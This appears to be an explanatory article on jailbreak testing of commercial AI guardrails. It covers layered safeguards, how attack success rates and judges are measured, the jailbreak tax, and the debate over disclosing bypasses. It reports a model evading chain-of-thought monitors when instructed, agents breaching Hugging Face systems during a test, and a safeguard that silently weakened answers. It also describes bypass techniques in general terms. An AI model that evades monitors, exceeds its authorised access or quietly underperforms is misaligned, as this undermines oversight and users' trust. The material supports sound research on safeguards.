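# Testing commercial AI guardrails by bypassing them: methods, ethics and disclosure

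## What AI guardrails are and what a bypass test is

Companies that sell access to large language models forbid some uses of them, such as getting help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. A guardrail, or safeguard, is any technical measure that stops a model from giving that help. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting the model that gets the forbidden help past its guardrails. In a guardrail evasion study, researchers attempt bypasses to measure how well the guardrails hold, much as security testers try to break into a client's network. In many of these studies, software now writes and sends the attacks. Developers of the leading models stack several guardrails, so what a successful bypass shows depends on which ones it got past.

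### One request and the layers it meets

When a chatbot user asks for a working exploit, meaning code that turns a flaw in someone else's software into unauthorised access, the first safeguard is the model itself. In refusal training, the developer teaches the model to decline such requests, often by training it on attempted jailbreaks too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its most capable broadly released model, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts with every other safeguard switched off. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also runs Astra with a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that it rates as higher risk.

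Training alone still lets too much through. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's models, describes separate monitors on inputs and outputs as standard for frontier models. These monitors are safety classifiers, models used only to judge what passes through. An input classifier reads the request and an output classifier reads the answer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that run during the conversation and can block the main model's response.

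OpenAI's version has two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a message touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the answer pauses on the user's screen while a second check runs, then either resumes or stops permanently. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

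Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this chain of thought as well. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads both the reasoning and the model's actions, but it mainly guards against a different danger, which is that the model oversteps its user's instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. The monitor runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to.

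If the exploit request gets through all of this, the conversation remains in the developer's logs. Anthropic analyses past traffic for patterns of misuse, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that users of Fable 5 must accept 30 days of data retention. Later review matters because an attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps and spread them over several sessions or accounts. Once an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may add monitoring, restrict what the account can do, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI calls this a coarse tool because defenders of computer systems often send the same kinds of request as attackers.

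Engineers call this layered arrangement defence in depth, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) depicts it as slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the layers miss different attacks. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same attacks. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. The company is also less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer, because it hypothesises that someone building a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

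### What a classifier gets wrong

A classifier can block or allow a request, and the request can be harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

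The 9,999 harmless requests in the left-hand column are false positives. The classifier blocks more than a hundred of them for each harmful request it stops, although both of its error rates look acceptable. This happens because the base rate of harmful requests is so low that even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more false positives than correct blocks. A classifier with one-tenth the false positive rate would still block about 1,000 harmless requests to stop the same 95 harmful ones.

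Developers can make a guardrail miss fewer harmful requests by letting it block more benign ones, or the reverse. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, expecting users to find this frustrating. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the filters as quite sensitive, but also quotes an early figure that more than 95% of sessions never fell back to the older model.

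SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risk, has measured the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Astra, the newer system, stopped more harmful requests but also refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. These rates come from a test set built to probe biology safeguards, so they would be misleading if applied to all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology. The two rates together are still far more informative than either alone, because a system that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests.

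### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic also uses the safety margin to sort jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but reaches only material inside the margin, which the company blocked out of caution and considers unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because the attacker does not have to start again for each request. On 30 June 2026, the day before it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic expected testers to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and knew of no universal one.

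FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The threshold lets FAR.AI count jailbreaks and compare companies, but FAR.AI had to choose where to set it. A technique that works on 70% of harmful biology requests would not count as universal on that basis, though an attacker could still use it for most such requests.

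The line between minor and narrow bypasses is harder for outsiders to apply because it depends on what the developer considers dangerous. Anthropic treats the discovery of software flaws as low-risk if other models or tools can already find them, and as high-risk if they cannot. Two people can therefore classify the same output differently. Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June 2026, and US export controls on the model followed. Anthropic still classified the bypass as minor.

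### Two tests that resemble a bypass test

A capability evaluation measures what the model can do without its guardrails. Testers switch off the classifiers and often use a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse. SecureBio ran its capability evaluations of Astra with the production classifiers off, and used a separate, safeguarded configuration for the refusal figures above. A high capability score shows how much the guardrails have to restrict, but does not measure how well they restrict it. Similarly, an accident during testing does not test guardrails that were switched off. OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the production safeguards were off as part of the test procedure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)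 states the company's belief, based on retrospective testing, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

A prompt injection test checks whether someone other than the user can turn the model against that user. The tester hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and sees whether the model follows them instead of the user's. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make the model break the developer's rules. Astra withstood 99.79% of prompt injection attacks in OpenAI's internal test, but that figure doesn't measure whether a user could persuade it to write an exploit. The two categories overlap somewhat, since OpenAI also counts a user's attempt to override the system's or developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection.

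To interpret a bypass test, one has to know which guardrail layers were on. OpenAI runs its fixed set of jailbreak prompts against the model alone, without the extra layers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in that set, largely because they were written to defeat earlier GPT models. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 jailbreak variants against GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. The attacks differed, so comparing the two results does not measure what the extra layers add, but it does show that honestly reported figures for one model's resistance to jailbreaks can differ widely.

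### Who runs the tests, and what they can see

Developers do much of this testing themselves, and they can see more of the system than other testers. OpenAI reported that one measured part of its automated attacks on Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under attack. Much of that internal work drew on the model's chain of thought and the text of the safeguard policies, neither of which outsiders can read. OpenAI also hired four private security firms and gave them partial (grey-box) access through a special connection that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Governments also test safeguards. Anthropic had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, try both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5.

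Someone with an ordinary account sees only the request, the answer, and perhaps a notice that a filter has stepped in. A bare refusal does not show whether the model or a classifier produced it. The tester cannot see the logs or any risk rating on the account. Because OpenAI may move a suspicious account to stricter settings, the two-hundredth prompt in a series may meet a stricter system than the first did. Some safeguards have left no visible trace. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov drew attention to a passage in the model's original system card which said that Anthropic would, without telling the user, limit the model's effectiveness on requests for help with building frontier language models. An outsider could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could do. Anthropic has since replaced that safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model.

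Outsiders have the advantage of being able to run the same attacks on every company's products. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement of its tests, FAR.AI criticizes developers for describing their safeguards in their own terms and usually comparing a model only with its predecessor. FAR.AI tested models from four companies under identical conditions. It took most of its 67 building blocks for attacks from published research, public code, and the forums and chat servers where hobbyists trade techniques, so academics and amateurs contributed to the results even where they ran none of the tests.

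These people disagree about what a bypass proves. A hobbyist known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots in which Fable 5 appeared to give useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the instructions its developer gives it. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. They also disagree about what the finder should do with a bypass. Pliny posted the claims on X. FAR.AI published a ranking with prices and sent the unredacted transcripts only to the affected companies. The four firms that OpenAI hired gave it their attack records.

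## How a bypass tool produces a measurement

A single prompt that obtains a forbidden answer shows that a bypass exists, but not how often it works or for which requests. To measure that, researchers use a tool that takes a set of harmful requests, rewrites them with known attack techniques and sends them to the model under test. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each answer counts as a successful bypass, and the tool combines the verdicts into an attack success rate. Researchers make choices at every step, and the same answers can yield a success rate of 23% or 71% depending on what they count as success.

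### Requests, attacks and targets

Early sets of harmful requests were often poor. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, then a popular set, asked for bomb-making instructions. Other sets included questions that nobody could answer, or that GPT-4 answered without a jailbreak, so a "success" on those questions did not measure the guardrail. Souly and colleagues put together 313 requests that leading models refused when asked directly, and checked that a person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour. The answers are therefore easy to grade and fairly safe to publish, but the set does not test for the rare expertise that worries developers most.

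Repetition among test prompts remains a problem. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, pooled 1,879 prompts from four public sets, found that many asked for the same thing in different words, and selected 81 by hand.

The next component, the generator, rewrites each request. Some techniques disguise the wording with odd spelling, codes or translation. Others give the request a respectable purpose or a fictional setting, spread it over several turns of conversation, or search automatically for text that makes the model comply. In some tools, a second model writes the prompts, reads the replies and tries again. An attack is adaptive if it changes in response to the defence, which a fixed list of prompts does not do.

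The tool usually reaches a commercial model through the company's API, which lets other software use the model. Testers can run open models on their own machines. The tool also sets options such as the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. A company's API and its chat product can have different guardrails, so a result for one may not apply to the other.

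Four open-source projects show how these parts fit together. Garak, a scanner maintained by the chip company NVIDIA, comes with attacks and judges ready to run. PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024, mainly provides components that testers use to build their own series of attacks. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, also from 2024, are benchmarks that fix the requests and the judge so that different groups can compare their results.

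| | Harmful requests | Attacks | Link to the target | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | Built into its "probes" | Built into its probes, with optional rewriting | "Generators" | "Detectors" |
| PyRIT | Data sets the tester loads | "Converters" and multi-turn strategies | "Targets" | "Scorers" |
| HarmBench | 320 text requests | 18 methods in the first release | Code for running open and commercial models | A classifier trained for the task |
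| JailbreakBench | 100 requests | Prompts that researchers submit | A standard workflow | A general model with fixed instructions |

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced its benchmark by comparing those 18 methods on 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that HarmBench's classifier agrees with human judgement about as well as GPT-4 does. JailbreakBench added rules for submitting attacks, which made results more transparent according to *JailbreakEval* (2024), a paper on a toolkit of judges. Both benchmarks are old for this field, but researchers in 2026 still use their requests and judges to test newer models. The maintainers of garak and PyRIT change the attacks and components between releases, so scans of the same model with different releases may not be comparable.

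### Success per attempt and per request

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of requests. If one attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 2%, the chance that at least one of n = 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. For the same attack on the same model, one researcher could therefore correctly report a 2% success rate for a single attempt, while another correctly reports 87% for an attacker who can make 100 attempts without losing the account.

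The calculation also assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that attempts succeed 4% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker has succeeded on only about 49% of them. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the attacker has still succeeded on only 2% after 100 attempts at each. Researchers therefore cannot work out the share of requests that will eventually succeed from the average per attempt. They have to make repeated attempts at each request and report how the successes are distributed across requests.

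Trying several techniques has a similar effect. Souly and colleagues ran 37 attack methods against GPT-4o and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for usefulness to the attacker. The best single method averaged 0.74. When they took the most effective method for each request, the average rose to 0.95.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju measured how much results vary by running 309 combinations of request, technique and model ten times each and grading the answers on a four-level scale, from full refusal to full compliance. In 49% of the combinations, all ten runs received the same grade, and in another 43% the grades differed by one level. They conclude that a single run is reliable enough. That is reasonable for averages on their scale, but when only full compliance counts as success, a difference of one level can turn a failure into a success. Ten runs are also too few to rule out rare successes. An attack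 with a 2% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 82% of the time.

### What counts as success

The simplest judge searches an answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into a little-used language and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. The answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. Their paper's title refers to such cases as "empty jailbreaks", in which the model does not refuse but gives the attacker nothing useful.

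To find out how much such answers distorted results, they paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and compared the ratings with those of nine automated judges. Counting every non-refusal as a success overstated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank attacks in the opposite order from the human raters, so it was no better for comparing them. HarmBench's classifier overstated the average by only 0.013.

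Their own judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model that first decides whether the answer is a refusal and then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it computes:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A non-refusing answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for conviction has those ratings converted to 0.25 and 0.5, and its score is their average, 0.375. A refusal and a page of confident but nonsensical text can both score 0.

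Dhahbi and Thimmaraju argue that a judge makes the opposite mistake when it counts only full compliance, because it misses answers that open with a refusal and then give away much of the information. Across their 3,312 tests of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.7% of the answers were full refusals, about 7% leaked some details, 41.7% gave most of what the request asked for, and 22.6% complied in full. The success rate is 22.6% if only full compliance counts, 52.7% if the four levels are weighted 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and would be 71.3% if every answer short of a full refusal counted.

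Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude from the 52.7% that conventional rates understate vulnerability by a factor of 2.3. This is right only if an answer at the third level is worth two-thirds as much to an attacker as a complete one, an assumption they did not test. For some tasks, the missing third may be the hard part. Their judge was Claude Sonnet 4, also one of the models under test. It matched their manual grading on 91 of 100 answers, but they gave it only the category of harm, not the original request, so it could not directly check whether an answer fulfilled the request.

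Most current judges, like StrongREJECT, assess the content of the answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled. JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. It breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer to each. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier was close behind.

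JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, did noticeably worse. Its accuracy on the second set was 85.5%, but most of those 330 answers were failures, which were easy to get right. Mu's percentages imply that the judge recorded 85 successes, 30 of which the human labellers had marked as failures. It also missed 18 of the 73 real successes. JADES recorded 77 successes on the same set, 10 of them wrongly.

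These error rates may not carry over to new studies. The answers came from older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and Mu ran five of the six judges on one shared language model, although not all of them were released to run on that model. JADES's developers also created one of the two sets, but JADES did best on the other set too.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Let t be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failed bypasses that it wrongly counts as successes. (This f concerns the judge, and has nothing to do with the harmless requests that a guardrail blocks.) If the true success rate is p, the judge will report:

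observed = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives:

p = (observed − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a judge reports a 12% success rate, with f = 5% and t = 90%. The corrected rate is 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%. False successes make up about 4.6 points of the reported 12%, or nearly two-fifths.

The correction is sensitive to f when successes are rare. If f were 8% in this example, the corrected rate would fall to 4.9%. If the judge had reported only 4%, the formula would give a negative number, which means the study could not distinguish the bypasses from the judge's errors. Researchers need to estimate f and t by having people label a sample of answers from their own study, because both rates depend on the kinds of answer the target gives.

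Repeated attempts make the problem much worse. A judge that mistakes 5% of failed attempts for successes has a 99.4% chance of recording at least one false success in 100 independent failed attempts. A study that made 100 attempts at each request and relied on this judge alone would report that nearly every request had got past the guardrail, even if none had. Reviewing the claimed successes by hand prevents this and takes much less work than reviewing every answer.

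### The quality of the answer

Even a specific and convincing answer can be wrong, and a judge without expert knowledge may not notice. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the difficulty by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

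tax = (accuracy without the refusals − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without the refusals

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the jailbroken model answered, which keeps the quality of answers separate from the success rate. If accuracy falls from 94% to 47%, the jailbreak tax is 50%, the share of the original accuracy that was lost.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack. Some barely reduced the model's accuracy, but others reduced it by up to 92%. The largest reductions came from attacks in which a second model repeatedly rewrote the request. The researchers found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. They also tested the refusals built into Claude 3.5 Haiku by rewording school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs and drugs. Two attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time,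 but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Ranking attacks by success rate alone can therefore give the wrong order. Suppose a model is normally right 94% of the time. An attack that succeeds on 90% of requests with a tax of 90% yields a correct answer about 8% of the time. An attack that succeeds on 40% of requests with no tax yields one about 38% of the time.

Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that the jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when it is jailbroken, is smaller for more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Experienced testers had developed most of the jailbreaks against deployed safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%, and only about 2% under the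 strongest automated attack. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues had found that the tax was about as high on the largest Llama 3.1 model as on much smaller ones, which gave some reason to think it offered lasting protection. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers no longer rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe.

The two studies differ in method as well as in the age of the models. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of posing the questions and kept the best result, so their figures reflect an attacker who makes some effort. They also used multiple-choice questions, which are easier than a long practical task. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act over several steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. The tax has become small for answering questions,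 but it may still be substantial for longer work.

### Finding the layer that failed

A developer cannot tell from a whole product's success rate what to repair, so Dhahbi and Thimmaraju propose a framework of four checkpoints. Each checkpoint examines either the request or the answer, and looks for either suspicious wording or harmful intent. They designed 13 rewriting techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and compared the answers with those to the same requests in plain form. If a model refuses the plain request but answers the rewritten one, they infer that the targeted checkpoint has failed. The table gives their weighted success rates.

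| Target of the attack | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Wording of the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Intent of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Intent of the answer | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Disguising the wording of a request achieved almost nothing, and character-level disguises did worse than asking plainly. Giving the request a respectable purpose worked far better. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju identify the checks on answers as the weakest part of the defence, but they acknowledge that the prompts aimed at the answer also gave the request a respectable purpose, so their design does not isolate those checks. For Claude, a respectable purpose alone raised the rate to 45%, and attacking the wording of the answer as well added only about six points. For GPT-5 it added 25 points, which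 is better evidence of a weakness in the checks on answers.

Inferring layers from the outside is also difficult because a given checkpoint may not exist as a separate component. Refusal training, for example, affects how a model handles both the request and its own answer. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe their pipeline as a useful abstraction, not as a claim about how the products work inside. Their results are better evidence about which kinds of disguise work than about which piece of software failed to block them.

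A tester who can see each layer's verdict can tell which layer stopped an attack. In *SoK*, a review that also re-tested existing guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) placed separate guardrails around open models and recorded two rates. The attack success rate counted only attacks that defeated both the guardrail and the model, while the second rate counted every attack that got past the guardrail, whatever the model then did. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, let through an average of 59.7% of attacks on a Llama 3 model, but the attack success rate was only 16.3%, compared with 23.7% without any guardrail. The model itself therefore refused many of the attacks that Prompt Guard missed, and a more compliant model behind the same classifier would be much more exposed.

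### Harmless requests, delay and cost

A guardrail that blocks too much can still score well if attack success rates are the only measure, so Wang and colleagues assess security, efficiency and utility. They measure security by the two rates above, efficiency by the extra waiting time and computer memory a guardrail requires, and utility by the share of harmless requests it lets through.

The utility test used 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 requests that sound harmful but are not. The second set matters because a guardrail that rarely blocks recipes and emails may still block many legitimate questions about medicines or computer security. One version of the SelfDefend guardrail blocked 22.1% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, while no guardrail blocked more than 8.3% of the ordinary instructions.

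GuardReasoner, when it checked requests before they reached the model, had the lowest attack success rate of the guardrails, at 13.5%. It was also among the slowest, used the most memory and had a comparatively high false positive rate. When Wang and colleagues averaged five measures into one score, this configuration came last and Prompt Guard, which had let most of the attacks through, came first. The separate figures are more useful than this ranking, because the average gives memory use the same weight as attack success, which few developers worried about biological weapons would accept.

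Testers can also rewrite harmless questions in the same way as the harmful ones. If the guardrail blocks both, it may be reacting to the rewriting itself. A low attack success rate may then be weak evidence of how it would handle the same harmful content rewritten in a different way.

### What a report has to state

Other researchers can only repeat or compare a measurement if the report states how the testers obtained it. At a minimum, they need:

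- The exact version of the model, the dates of the tests and the guardrails that were active. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested models as they stood in January 2026 and warn that updates may make exact repetition impossible.
- The settings, including temperature, answer length and reasoning effort. Opus 4.6 scored well below its published results in Zhu and colleagues' standard set-up, so they also ran it at maximum effort.
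- The number of requests, the number of attempts at each, and whether the success rate counts attempts or requests.
- The judge's version and instructions, the threshold for success, and its error rates on a sample that people have labelled. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider can change it too.
- The results on harmless requests under the same settings.
- Confidence intervals, with an explanation of how the researchers calculated them.

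The last item often gets too little care. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate an average score to within about 0.05 with 90% confidence in the worst case. A study can't reach the same precision by rewriting a few requests many times, because different versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju ran 1,104 tests on each model. If all of these were independent, the 95% margin of error would be at most about 3 percentage points. But the tests came from 81 requests, and if every version of a request had the same outcome, the margin could be as wide as 11 points. GPT-5 fully complied in 25.8% of the tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26.9%, a difference too small to rank the two models even if all the tests were independent.

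## The case for making bypass findings public

A tester who has measured a bypass has to decide whom to tell, and when. Some testers publish the technique at once, with a prompt that works. Others tell the developer first and publish after a fix or an agreed period, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Both groups object to keeping findings secret permanently, as some bounty programmes require through non-disclosure agreements. They disagree about whether to publish during the weeks or months before the developer blocks the bypass, when attackers could use it.

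### Publishing at once

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Within four hours, Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who later posted the disputed Fable 5 screenshots, shared a prompt on X that got past the model's restrictions. With it, ChatGPT would write explicit lyrics or try to diagnose a patient from an X-ray. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), Pliny called disclosing jailbreak techniques "a public service" and said that public testers were in a way doing the companies' job for them.

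Pliny argued that published jailbreaks show people what current models can really do, and hoped they would convince people that content filters are largely fruitless. Jailbreaks also unlock uses that Pliny considers good, such as humour and medical or financial analysis. Pliny added that "offense is the best defense", because responsible attacks are the best chance of finding harmful flaws and patching them in time.

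First, publishing a working prompt lets users test a model's safeguards themselves. A business that builds a product on a commercial model otherwise mostly has to take the developer's word for how well the safeguards work, and a private report to the developer doesn't change that.

Pliny has held to this position when companies offered money. Pliny leads BT6, a group of 28 hackers. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast with Pliny and fellow jailbreaker John V, describes the group as uninterested in any work whose data it cannot open-source. Pliny demanded open data from an Anthropic jailbreaking challenge and did not compete for its $30,000 bounty. In August 2025 OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models with a $500,000 challenge for reporting new risks. Pliny posted a jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it to OpenAI, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day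 1* (2025).

Maintainers of open testing tools make a more modest argument. The home page of NVIDIA's scanner *garak* gives its aim as to "lift the LLM security poverty line", meaning to help organisations that cannot afford good security of their own, and the maintainers give this as their reason for making it open-source. A small firm with a customer-service chatbot can then run known attacks on it before a stranger does. Attackers can run the same scanner, but they could already collect techniques from forums and chat servers, which the firm's staff rarely have time to do. This is a good argument for releasing collections of known attacks, but a weaker one for posting a new bypass on the day a model comes out, because that gives attackers something they lacked.

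Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) oppose immediate publication, but provide some of the best evidence that developers respond to public pressure. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they report that in October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, privately emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

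Anthropic, by contrast, opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the US government intervened over that model. Anyone can use it without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks remains closed. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, attribute the difference to outside pressure, arguing that the risk is no smaller in biology than in computer security. Two programmes at one company are weak evidence for this, and Anthropic may consider biological findings more dangerous to disclose. But the pressure in this case came from a government after researchers had reported a bypass, so nobody needed to post a working prompt on social media to create it.

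Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that people could use a powerful jailbreak posted on social media to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. Pliny and John V reply, in Latent Space's summary, that guardrails are "security theater". They argue that locking down a commercial model is futile because open-source models are close behind, and that the real safety work is in the systems around the model and in the physical world.

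This reply depends on how capable the open models are. If a freely available model already gives the same help, a published bypass adds little. It is weakest when a company has just released a model more capable than any open one, which is when Pliny tends to post. It is also hard to reconcile with Pliny's claim to be helping companies patch their flaws, since there is little point in patching a guardrail that does nothing for safety. In 2024 Pliny said that, to their knowledge, no company had fully patched any of their jailbreaks, and that retrying an old prompt a few times or changing a few words would get it working again. If so, those posts informed users but also gave attackers prompts that they could keep using with little effort.

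Different readers need different parts of a bypass finding. Users need to know that a bypass exists, which products it affects and how often it works. Defenders also need the technique, but neither group needs the harmful answers. FAR.AI published its ranking but kept the full transcripts private. Coordinated disclosure also staggers the release, giving defenders the details before the public.

### How coordinated disclosure works for software

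Security researchers and software companies argued for years over when to publish flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the result, coordinated disclosure, a "hard-won compromise". The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has brokered such disclosures since 1988.

The finder first reports the flaw to the company that makes the software, or to CERT/CC, which is especially useful when several companies share the flaw or the maker does not answer. The recipient then reproduces the flaw to confirm that it is real and find out which versions have it. During an embargo, typically of a few months, the company writes a fix and the finder does not publish, but can still tell other affected parties in private. Once the fix is out, CERT/CC publishes an advisory listing the affected products and what users should do. The flaw may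 also receive a CVE number, an entry in a shared catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

The finder must wait before publishing, which gives the company time to respond before attackers learn the details. The company still faces public pressure to act because it knows from the start that the finding will come out.

CERT/CC has already used this process for a jailbreak. After Dave Kuszmar reported a way around ChatGPT's safeguards, CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published an advisory, written by Cullen (2025), on 30 January, 45 days later. The advisory states that OpenAI had mitigated the problem and quotes a spokesperson thanking the finder. The existing process can therefore handle a bypass, at least when it involves only one company and the company cooperates.

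### What changes when the flaw is in a model

A software company can usually find the faulty lines of code and replace them, but a model has no such lines. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, so its flaws are often harder to pin down even when they are easy to exploit. A developer can train the model to refuse more, show a classifier examples of the attack, or restrict suspicious accounts. These measures make a bypass succeed less often but may not remove it, and an attacker who can keep trying may still get through. Someone therefore has to decide how low a success rate counts as fixed, and an embargo that lasts "until the fix" has no clear end.

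One technique may work on several companies' models. A finder who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, and they may learn of the problem only when the first developer agrees to publication. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel list others who may need to know, including suppliers of training data, hosting services, app developers and government agencies. A complete list is hard to draw up because companies often build models into products without telling the public, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

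Evidence of a bypass can itself be dangerous. A researcher can prove a software flaw harmlessly, for example by making the calculator open on the target computer, but the most direct proof that a guardrail against chemical weapons has failed is the text it was supposed to withhold. If the evidence is sexual images of children, even possessing or submitting it may be a crime. The technique also needs protection, since attackers may be able to use it for requests the finder never tried. An advisory with the level of technical detail normal for software could therefore do harm long after the first repair.

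### Standard reports and public programmes

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was the most broadly supported early proposal for adapting the software process to AI. Its 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and several universities. They wanted the process to cover all kinds of flaws in general-purpose AI, not only jailbreaks.

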